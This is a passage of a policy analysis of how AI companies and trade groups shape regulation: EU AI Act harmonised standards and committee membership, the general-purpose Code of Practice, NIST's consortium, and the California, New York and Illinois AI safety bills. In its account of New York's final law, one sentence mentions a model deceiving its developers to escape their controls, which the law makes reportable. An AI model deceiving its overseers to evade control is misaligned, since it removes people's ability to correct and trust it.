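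### Do safety tools displace legal oversight?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technology to weaken regulation. A company might, for example, use encryption or synthetic data to move its handling of data outside the scope of a privacy law. Companies can also use evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases to shift regulators' attention towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A tool can weaken regulation even if it also protects people.

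The second argument fits much of what the FMF does. Its members helped define what a framework contains, and California then made developers follow frameworks they had largely written themselves. If governments adopt the jailbreak scale, they would judge a failed safeguard by what it adds to the tools attackers already have, a standard that suits developers. And because tests exist for only some dangers, officials may concentrate on those the industry has chosen to measure.

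Yew and Judge's argument is weaker if they mean that voluntary measures keep binding ones away. In California and Europe, legal duties followed voluntary frameworks. Legislators may have found it easier to require what companies were already doing, since companies could hardly call it impossible. OpenAI, an FMF member, has since asked for more law. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to set harmonised rules on transparency and accountability and to require developers to secure their systems. This is also compatible with self-interest, because a large developer can comply more easily with one set of familiar rules than with many unfamiliar ones. Intent is the hardest thing to establish, since a company that sincerely wanted good regulation and one that wanted weak regulation might both publish the same benchmark.

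Defenders of the industry's role reply that regulators have few usable measures of their own. The Fable dispute supports their point. The government tested the model, let it go ahead, and then restricted it over a finding whose importance was disputed. With a published scale, even a flawed one, each side would have had to state which facts it was relying on. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, from August 2026, also argues that the private sector has much more knowledge of AI safety.

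Semafor defended a White House plan to assess the cybersecurity risks of the most powerful models. The government had discussed the plan with OpenAI and Anthropic and asked developers to submit models 30 days before release, but did not intend to publish the details. Safety advocates objected to the secrecy. Semafor acknowledged that governments do not use secret tests for new medicines or cars, but argued that the science was too immature for the government to have much to hide, and that some knowledge of hacking abilities was worth keeping private. Both points may be right, but they justify consulting developers and withholding dangerous details, not hiding the criteria. If the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of them the two companies wrote. The FMF's scale is easier to criticise because the FMF published it and asked for comments.

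Officials can use an industry's measurements without accepting its judgement of what the results should mean. A regulator could adopt the Frontier Model Forum's four categories but fix the baseline at the tools available on a set date, so that weaker safeguards elsewhere would not lower the rating. It could also have its own staff do the scoring, and decide in advance which ratings require a developer to notify the government or withdraw a model. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) is compatible with this approach. It describes the choice of baseline as an open question and acknowledges that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public discussion beyond the companies.

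## Seats on official standards committees

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level. Legislators did not define "acceptable" in the Act and left such details to harmonised standards, which company employees, consultants, academics and campaigners write in technical committees. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume it complies with the matching part of the law.

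Companies don't have to follow a standard, but a company that doesn't must show in some other way that it complies with the law, so most companies will probably follow the standard. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, with no outside examiner. A loosely worded standard can therefore weaken a duty that the European Parliament spent years debating.

*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire. Under the Act, a committee may have to decide how much bias a hiring system can show, normally a question for legislators or judges. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of the European committee, told the group that standards tend to prescribe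 a process more than a result, which makes the result harder to enforce. A company could take every prescribed step to detect bias and still sell a biased system.

### From the law to a standard

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI standards. Their members are Europe's national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to work on AI. The European Commission formally asked them for standards in May 2023 and revised the request in 2025. In February 2026, the Commission described most of the route below in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

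| Step | Who acts | Where companies and associations come in |
|---|---|---|
| The law states a requirement | Parliament and member states | Ordinary lobbying |
| Request for a standard | Commission | Consultation beforehand |
| Drafting | JTC 21's working groups | Their staff and consultants write and edit the text |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Anyone in a member country can comment |
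| Formal vote | National standards bodies | They sit on the national committees that decide each country's position |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | No formal role |
| Objection after citation | Parliament or a member state | Ordinary lobbying |

Companies probably have the most influence during drafting. A working group often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for years. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the other members then argue over that text. The closer the final standard stays to the policy, the less the company has to change.

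The Commission has registered seven officials as observers of JTC 21. They attend meetings and explain what the law requires, but they do not write the standards or vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard that does not comply with the law, but it says it cannot otherwise interfere with the technical content. Its main power therefore comes at the end, when a rejection would waste more of everyone's time.

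### What a seat costs

An expert normally joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen an expert defend a comment from a colleague at the same company who represented a different country.

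The time required to take part matters more than the fee. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described collecting comments and attending meetings as a full-time job. A national AI committee may have over a hundred members, but an officer active in one said about 20 follow the work and at most five write the standards. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Experts also usually pay for their own travel.

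Small companies have the same problem. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, also found that participation and influence in the committees were unequal, and that the cost of complying with standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, so the complaint comes partly from within the industry. He also runs a company that tests AI systems, which gives him an interest in the standards.

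The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. Their average annual grants cover all European standards work, of which AI is only a part:

- Small Business Standards: €1.65 million
- ANEC, for consumers: €1.37 million
- ECOS, for the environment: €833,000
- ETUC, for workers: €366,000

These organisations have no vote, but the money has enabled two of them to lead working groups. Small Business Standards leads the group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads the one on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

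More paid seats would help most during drafting, since a person who attends every meeting can change a text that few others have time to read. They would have less effect on the formal vote, because only the national bodies vote. To influence that vote, the EU or its member states would also have to pay consumer groups and unions to join national committees. This could cost far more than the current grants, which total about €4.2 million a year.

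### The disputed count of members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee and added others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55% of the total. Academics and think-tank staff made up 16% and civil society 9%.

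More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of these firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four. At least two members worked for DigitalEurope, the Brussels trade group.

The count has limits. The Commission put the number of registered experts at over 200, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, put it at more than 300. The method may overrepresent consultants, who have a good reason to advertise their membership to clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

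The European Commission has given two different replies. In January 2025, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. In February 2026, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

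The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Some members may have joined or left between the counts, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Which side has a majority could also depend on how consultants are counted. Without the 24 consultants, industry's share in Corporate Europe Observatory's count falls from 55% to 38%. A consultant might call herself independent while a technology company pays her, and the committee's rules do not require her to name her clients publicly.

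The national committees provide firmer evidence, since some of them publish lists of their members. The table combines figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025).

| National AI committee | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | About half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
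| Netherlands | 58% | – | Fewer members than Philips has branches represented |

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, so Microsoft cannot cast Ireland's vote as it likes. But the head can influence the committee's discussion beforehand and choose how strongly to defend the agreed position in Brussels.

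Majorities also matter less than in a parliament, because working groups decide by consensus. A company with two persistent experts may have more influence than 20 companies that rarely attend. Headcounts can't measure this influence, and neither the Commission's figures nor its critics' show who wrote which clause.

### Disclosing employers

The online platform JTC 21 uses lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so a Microsoft employee in the Irish delegation appears as a representative of Ireland. Under the code of conduct, participants are not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others when they pass on information from meetings, unless those people agree or the official minutes include these details.

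Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission refused to apply those rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude every company that sells AI, and JTC 21 would lose people who know how the systems work.

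This is a good reason to let companies stay on the committee, but it does little to justify hiding who they are, since an expert can name her employer and keep her seat. The Commission's point about the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, better supports withholding drafts than withholding names, because a free draft might replace a sale and a list of employers would not.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court did not decide whether this also applies to minutes and lists of participants. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop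 AI standards, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply.

Disclosure would cost less than the other proposed reforms and would settle the argument over the count. It would also let a national body notice when several European delegations had sent people from the same company. However, it would not give consumer groups the staff to attend the meetings.

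### The international committee and the quality standard

Some of the debate takes place outside Europe, in JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the global standards organisations ISO and IEC. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a Huawei executive chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. People involved in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that large technology companies were even more dominant in SC 42. The consumer and union groups that the EU funds have no automatic right to attend SC 42.

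European standards bodies often adopt international texts, partly because companies prefer to follow one standard worldwide. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was preparing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies.

The clearest dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for the AI Act's quality management requirement. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

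The standard did not fit the Act, which covers products and is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, and it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation. The same expert said that under the international definition of risk, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits.

The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to decide what to keep. The result, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that follows the standard can presume it meets the Act's quality management requirement.

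The companies had a majority, the editor's support and a finished text, but they lost their main demand because an official had the power to refuse to cite the standard. But the dispute delayed work on the standard for over a year, and the AI Act's duties depended on standards like it being ready on time.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission had wanted the standards by 2025. The Act's main duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and education, on August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. When the first date approached without usable standards, the EU postponed both. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

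Late standards were the main official reason for the delay, though several countries had also been slow to appoint enforcement authorities (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, 2026). EN 18286 came 11 weeks after the original deadline and covers only one of the requirements. It appeared to be the only AI standard the EU had cited by early December 2026.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the committee. There is no direct evidence of this, and there are simpler explanations. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the committee had a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments on drafts, which suggests that this stage had been taking too long. Officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 found problems with the level of detail and with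 how the standards fitted together. Many companies also wanted the standards early so that they could plan.

Still, companies that wanted more time had little reason to hurry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They eventually got a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. The duties on general-purpose models, which they had also asked to pause, began on schedule in August 2025.

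If a standards committee fails, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which would serve the same legal purpose as a harmonised standard. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance.

A fallback could speed up a committee even if the Commission never used it, because members who know what will happen without an agreement have a reason to reach one, like the companies that negotiate under threat of a strict law. This works best if the Commission announces a date in advance. If it only promises to reconsider after the committee fails, members can still gain by delaying.

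Writing specifications would also take expertise that the Commission may not have. About a dozen officials took part in the 2025 review, and reviewing a text is easier than writing one. The Commission would probably have to consult many of the same companies, but it would be publicly accountable for the result and could choose and name its advisers. A sensible compromise would be to prepare fallback texts only on the subjects where a late or weak standard would do the most harm to people's rights.

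### Lobbying on the 2026 amendments

The postponement was part of a larger set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Germany and other member states, backed by industrial federations, wanted to remove several kinds of product, including medical devices, toys and lifts, from the Act's direct requirements. Separate safety laws for each product would have covered the AI instead. Negotiations broke down over this in April 2026, and the deal reached in May removed only machinery from the direct requirements.

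Siemens, a large maker of industrial equipment, was among the main supporters of the machinery exemption, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. The Commission later made the chair of Siemens' supervisory board, Jim Hagemann Snabe, an unpaid envoy for industrial AI, and the Ombudsman is investigating how the Commission handled possible conflicts of interest. Siemens also belongs to European Tech Creators, a new lobby group whose members include SAP, ASML, Mistral and Airbus. The group plans to meet the Commission's president at least once a quarter, according to Antena 3's *Scandal la Comisia Europeană*.

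Industry did not get everything it wanted in the amendments. The Commission had tried to drop the duty to register systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but legislators kept it, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. Legislators also banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent. The machinery exemption is the best evidence of influence, but the push for it came from European manufacturers and their governments. The American developers who are the subject of most complaints about JTC 21 had much less to do with machinery.

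### The code for general-purpose models

The Act relies on the voluntary Code of Practice for the models behind chatbots, at least at first, rather than on harmonised standards. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part in drafting the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, controlled the text. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

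The drafters published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025. The European branch of CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, objected to the third. It said the duties on copyright and transparency went too far and could expose trade secrets, and outside risk assessments were too burdensome. The final code kept outside assessments for the riskiest models. Developers can skip them if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified assessors and found none.

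Other provisions became easier for developers to meet. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the final code's list of four omits it. The third draft also combined the documentation requirements into a single form. There were other reasons to make both changes. Discrimination often depends on how an employer or bank uses a model, which its developer may not know, and a single form also helps the officials who read it.

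CCIA still called the final code a disproportionate burden in July 2025. Its members Google and Amazon signed it anyway, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Mistral, among 26 initial signatories. CCIA's criticism did not reliably indicate what its members would accept. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Even the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was not united, as only five of its six members signed the code, which resembled its members' own frameworks.

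The argument over what the code means continued after the companies signed it. One commitment requires developers to divide responsibility for risk among people who oversee it, manage it, monitor it and check the others' work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, analyses how to interpret this commitment. Interpretation has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

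The Commission could also give the code general validity across the EU by adopting it in an implementing act. This would apply both the concessions developers won in the voluntary text and the duties Meta rejected more widely. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 that covers how the Commission decides whether to adopt such an act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

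### The American consortium

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's presumption of compliance. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, and in February 2024 it formed a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help. The FMF, all six of its current members, and trade groups such as BSA and ITI joined, as did universities, unions and civil society groups. NIST published the names, so outsiders could at least see which employers were involved.

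The consortium's working groups advised on red teaming, tests of dangerous capabilities, synthetic content and other subjects. NIST wrote and published the guidance itself, so it is hard to trace a passage to a particular member. Such guidance can later gain legal weight. Texas, for example, gives companies a defence under its AI law if they substantially follow NIST's advice on generative AI.

NIST had set up the consortium to support its AI Safety Institute. In March 2025, Wired reported that a new agreement for members no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and included a request to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the industry's main contact in government for testing and voluntary standards, and also had the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary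 regulation" of American technology abroad.

The companies kept their seats after these changes, but the government that convened them now had different goals. Any member who wanted stricter safety guidance had lost the government as an ally, even if no company had asked for the new wording. CAISI's foreign task also gives American developers official support when they argue for lighter international standards, including ones Europe might later adopt.

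## Lobbying on AI safety bills

Trade groups lobby over whether AI developers should have legal duties, as well as over the standards that set out the details of those duties. In the United States, the main disputes have been over four state bills on the most capable models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The other three passed, but California and New York first dropped several of the provisions developers liked least.

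### How a trade group works on a bill

Lobbying can start before a bill is introduced. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member behind the RAISE Act, sent a draft to the top AI companies in 2024 and another that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some groups replied in detail, while others, including Californian venture capital groups, proposed no changes and later paid for campaigns against the bill. Comments at this stage are hard to trace because a sponsor can adopt them before the public sees any text.

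After a sponsor introduces a bill, associations write to legislative leaders and committees, often jointly. Eight organisations and one think-tank official signed a May 2025 letter opposing the RAISE Act (R Street Institute, *Multi association letter RAISE Act*, 2025). The signatories included BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, as well as policy institutes that don't represent companies. An association may then send its own letter on points the joint letter left out.

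Associations also propose amendments, sometimes in a redline, which is a copy of the bill marked up with their preferred wording. Just before a vote, they may send every member of the chamber a floor alert, a short notice urging a vote for or against the bill.

If the bill passes, the association can still ask for a veto, and it then has to persuade only the governor. New York's governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsor and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The legislature later passes these as a separate bill. The talks are private, so outsiders who see the amendments can't tell who asked for them.

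After a bill becomes law, officials write the detailed rules. RAISE gives this power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office may let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. An association that wants uniform rules could press the office to accept a federal rule, and probably few people outside the industry would notice.

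### SB 1047 and a documented amendment

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

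TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce and the AI Alliance opposed the bill. Several of the largest developers also opposed it in their own names. Google warned of fragmented regulation and OpenAI warned that research would move abroad, according to the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, supported the bill.

Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener changed it. In July 2024 it asked him to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. Amendments in August did both, at least in part, and Wiener publicly credited Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". This is the best-documented case of industry influence on any of the four bills, because the request is dated, the amendments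 match it and the sponsor acknowledged it. But the request came from a single company, and the associations that opposed the bill still opposed it after the changes.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. The trade groups wanted the veto but shared only part of his reasoning, because addressing his first objection would mean regulating more models, which they opposed.

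### SB 53 and the missing records

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency and incident reporting. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach, making safety frameworks mandatory but not banning the release of dangerous models. Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics and technology companies, still lobbied against it. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

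Shortly before the final votes, legislators cut the maximum fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and removed a requirement for outside audits. They also changed the reporting rules so that a developer must report the theft of its model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The San Francisco Public Press attributes these changes to lobbying. Industry representatives had told Wiener that they disliked the earlier versions, and the changes favored the industry. Wiener had another reason to compromise, because Newsom had vetoed his previous bill. Lobbying probably contributed. But Wiener did not respond to a request for records of his contacts with the industry, and legislative officials declined to release them, so nobody can show which company or association asked for which change.

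### What the associations wrote about the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They would have needed a safety protocol with reasonable protections against "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes, such as biological weapons. The version that passed in June 2025 also banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

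On June 3, CCIA (2025) asked Assembly leaders to hold the bill without a vote. It argued that liability for other people's use of a model "would significantly reduce development and use of frontier models in New York". CCIA also objected to a clause against contracts that shift liability to users, because open-source licences usually do this. A week later, the AI Alliance (2025) told legislative leaders that the bill's duties were "unworkable" and would probably amount to a "de facto ban on the release of large open source models".

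The legislature passed RAISE on June 12. Five days later, CCIA and NetChoice each asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA also made its case in a press release (CCIA, 2025). Tech:NYC (2025) said in a public statement on June 18 that RAISE and other recent bills "would squander our state's position as a leader in AI".

An earlier print of the bill, 6953-A, published by the New York State Senate, was narrower than some of these descriptions. It let the attorney general fine developers for breaching their own duties, such as by failing to put safeguards in place, but did not make them generally liable for what their users did. Harm that another person caused counted only if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. The joint letter also warned that new models might need state approval, but 6953-A did not require it.

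The May signatories may have read an older version of the bill. They objected to fines based on a company's computing costs and headcount, while print A capped the main fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If the sponsors changed the fines after receiving the letter, the associations may have won a concession before the bill passed, but it is unclear whether the letter came before print A.

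All three of the longer arguments about liability used cars as an analogy. CCIA wrote that a mechanic who modifies an engine is to blame if it explodes, the joint letter rejected holding a carmaker responsible for every accident, and Hedger (2025), in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, made the same point about speeding drivers. The comparison is fair for liability. But carmakers must also meet crash-safety standards and recall defective cars, and RAISE's duties to test models and report incidents were more like those rules than like liability.

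The associations had a better case when they complained that RAISE was vague. The bill used terms such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk", and a developer could not be sure in advance how a court would apply them. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he added that many laws have this problem.

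Supporters also sometimes overstated what the bill would do. In December, Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) presented RAISE as a protection for families, some of whom had lost children to harms they linked to chatbots and social media. The bill would have done little about such cases, since it dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses.

### What Hochul changed

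Hochul sent the legislature a rewrite on December 9. The new text was almost identical to SB 53, which AI companies and start-ups had urged New York to follow, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors negotiated some stricter terms, and Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it. In her signing memo, she wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

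The table compares the two versions with the associations' letters from May and June 2025. The replacement text comes mainly from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Replacement text | Objection in the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | No ban | Yes, to rules before release in general |
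| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Yes, but not a request for a revenue test |
| Computing threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes, from the AI Alliance |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, to an apparently older formula |
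| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | No |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Report if it results in death or injury | No |

The associations asked Hochul to veto the bill, but she signed a weaker version instead. Developers gained a great deal from her rewrite, though the changes only loosely matched the associations' letters. The law kept the computing threshold, which the AI Alliance had called arbitrary. Hochul also weakened the provision on stolen model weights, which none of the letters had mentioned, because she took the wording from California.

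Print A had also required yearly outside audits, which the joint letter opposed. Accounts of Hochul's rewrite do not list audits among the provisions she cut, so legislators probably removed them before the June vote. The replacement requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

Some press reports made the rewrite of New York's AI safety bill sound more favourable to the industry than it was. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that Hochul had given companies longer to report incidents, but the rewrite kept the 72-hour limit. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul had proposed 15 days, as in California, and the sponsors negotiated the 72-hour limit back in. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that incidents now count only after someone has been harmed.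 This is true of most categories, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers with revenue below $500 million must still report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

Lobbying almost certainly affected the result. Companies had asked for a law like SB 53, and Hochul proposed one. The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said he and Bores felt strong pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. Donors and super PACs were active at the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the associations' letters. Hochul also had her own reasons to copy a law that another Democratic governor had just signed, including consistency between the two states.

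Of the 79 letters that legislators received, 73 supported the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That support may have helped the bill pass, but Hochul still rewrote it.

### Members and associations in New York

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law Hochul signed and also called for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. They disagreed with the trade groups less than it seems, because the two sides were mostly judging different texts. The trade groups had attacked the June bill, which Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, had also criticised, while the companies were praising the deal to replace it.

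Tech:NYC (2025) changed its position in the same way. On the day Hochul signed the bill, the group welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". A trade group's or company's position on one version of a bill therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other versions.

The Future of Life Institute linked the associations' campaign to Google and Meta but listed no link to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies, which praised the final law, may therefore not have belonged to the groups that fought the bill.

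The AI Alliance is a clearer example of an association speaking without its members. Its members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon, as well as companies such as Meta and IBM. In November 2025 it began running advertisements claiming that RAISE would "stifle job growth". Field asked nine universities and engineering schools whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern University replied, and it did not comment before publication. Some of the universities may have agreed with the advertisements, but there is no evidence that they approved them. New Yorkers who saw well-known universities on the membership list could easily have assumed the campaign had academic support.

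### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. The bill requires audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. California had dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53, and New York's final law did not include one.

Auditors under SB 315 can report that a company broke a promise in its framework, but they do not have to judge whether the framework was good enough, so a company with modest promises could pass easily. Still, SB 315 shows that a concession in one state can be temporary. Bores made a similar point after the RAISE deal, saying it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Each state may go a little further than the last, which gives trade groups a reason to seek a federal law that prevents states from doing so.

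### The case against state bills

The associations argue that safety laws would hurt small companies most. In their joint letter, they wrote that new developers lack the staff and money to complete reviews before every release, and that New York had more than 2,000 AI start-ups to lose. Gounardes replied in a press release on the New York State Senate website that RAISE applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million training advanced models. Almost no start-up spends that much, which answers the claim that the bill would burden start-ups directly.

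The AI Alliance made a stronger, indirect version of this argument, that if large developers stopped releasing open models, start-ups that build on them would have to pay for closed models or use older ones. How much this would hurt start-ups depends on whether developers would really withhold their models from New York. The revenue threshold also helps the unusual start-ups that train large models without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, is thought to be one. The original bill would probably have covered it fully, but the replacement would impose only the lighter duties on it.

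The trade groups also doubt that the bills would make anyone safer. Chamber of Progress told Hochul that RAISE lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare", and the AI Alliance predicted that paperwork would distract companies from reducing real risks. Nobody can yet measure how many disasters a published safety plan prevents, so the sponsors cannot prove the groups wrong. Bores replied that companies had not kept their 2023 promises to the White House and had released models without safety documentation. In his view, a legal minimum protects companies that want to be careful from rivals that skip precautions to make money sooner. His argument is a good reason to make existing promises binding, but a weaker reason to adopt rules that go well beyond them.

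NetChoice also objected on constitutional grounds. Hedger argued that forcing companies to describe how they would reduce harm compels speech, and cited a 2024 federal appeals court decision in NetChoice's case against a California law on children's online safety. A trade group that regularly sues states can use such an argument to influence a bill before any court has ruled on it, because legislators may prefer removing a clause to defending it in court for years.

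Associations most often argue that state laws will conflict. Hedger called the prospect of many different state rules an "untenable compliance nightmare". No company can obey two laws if one bans what the other requires, but most of these laws differ only in how strict they are, and a company can usually follow the stricter rule everywhere. For example, a developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send California a report at the same time, well before its 15-day deadline.

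The associations reasonably object that if companies adopt the strictest state's rules nationwide, that state sets policy for people who cannot vote in its elections. The joint letter warned that New York would become a "de facto national regulator". Bores and Gounardes agreed that a federal standard would be better, though Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". They disagreed with the associations about what to do while Congress fails to pass a standard.

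### The campaign for federal preemption

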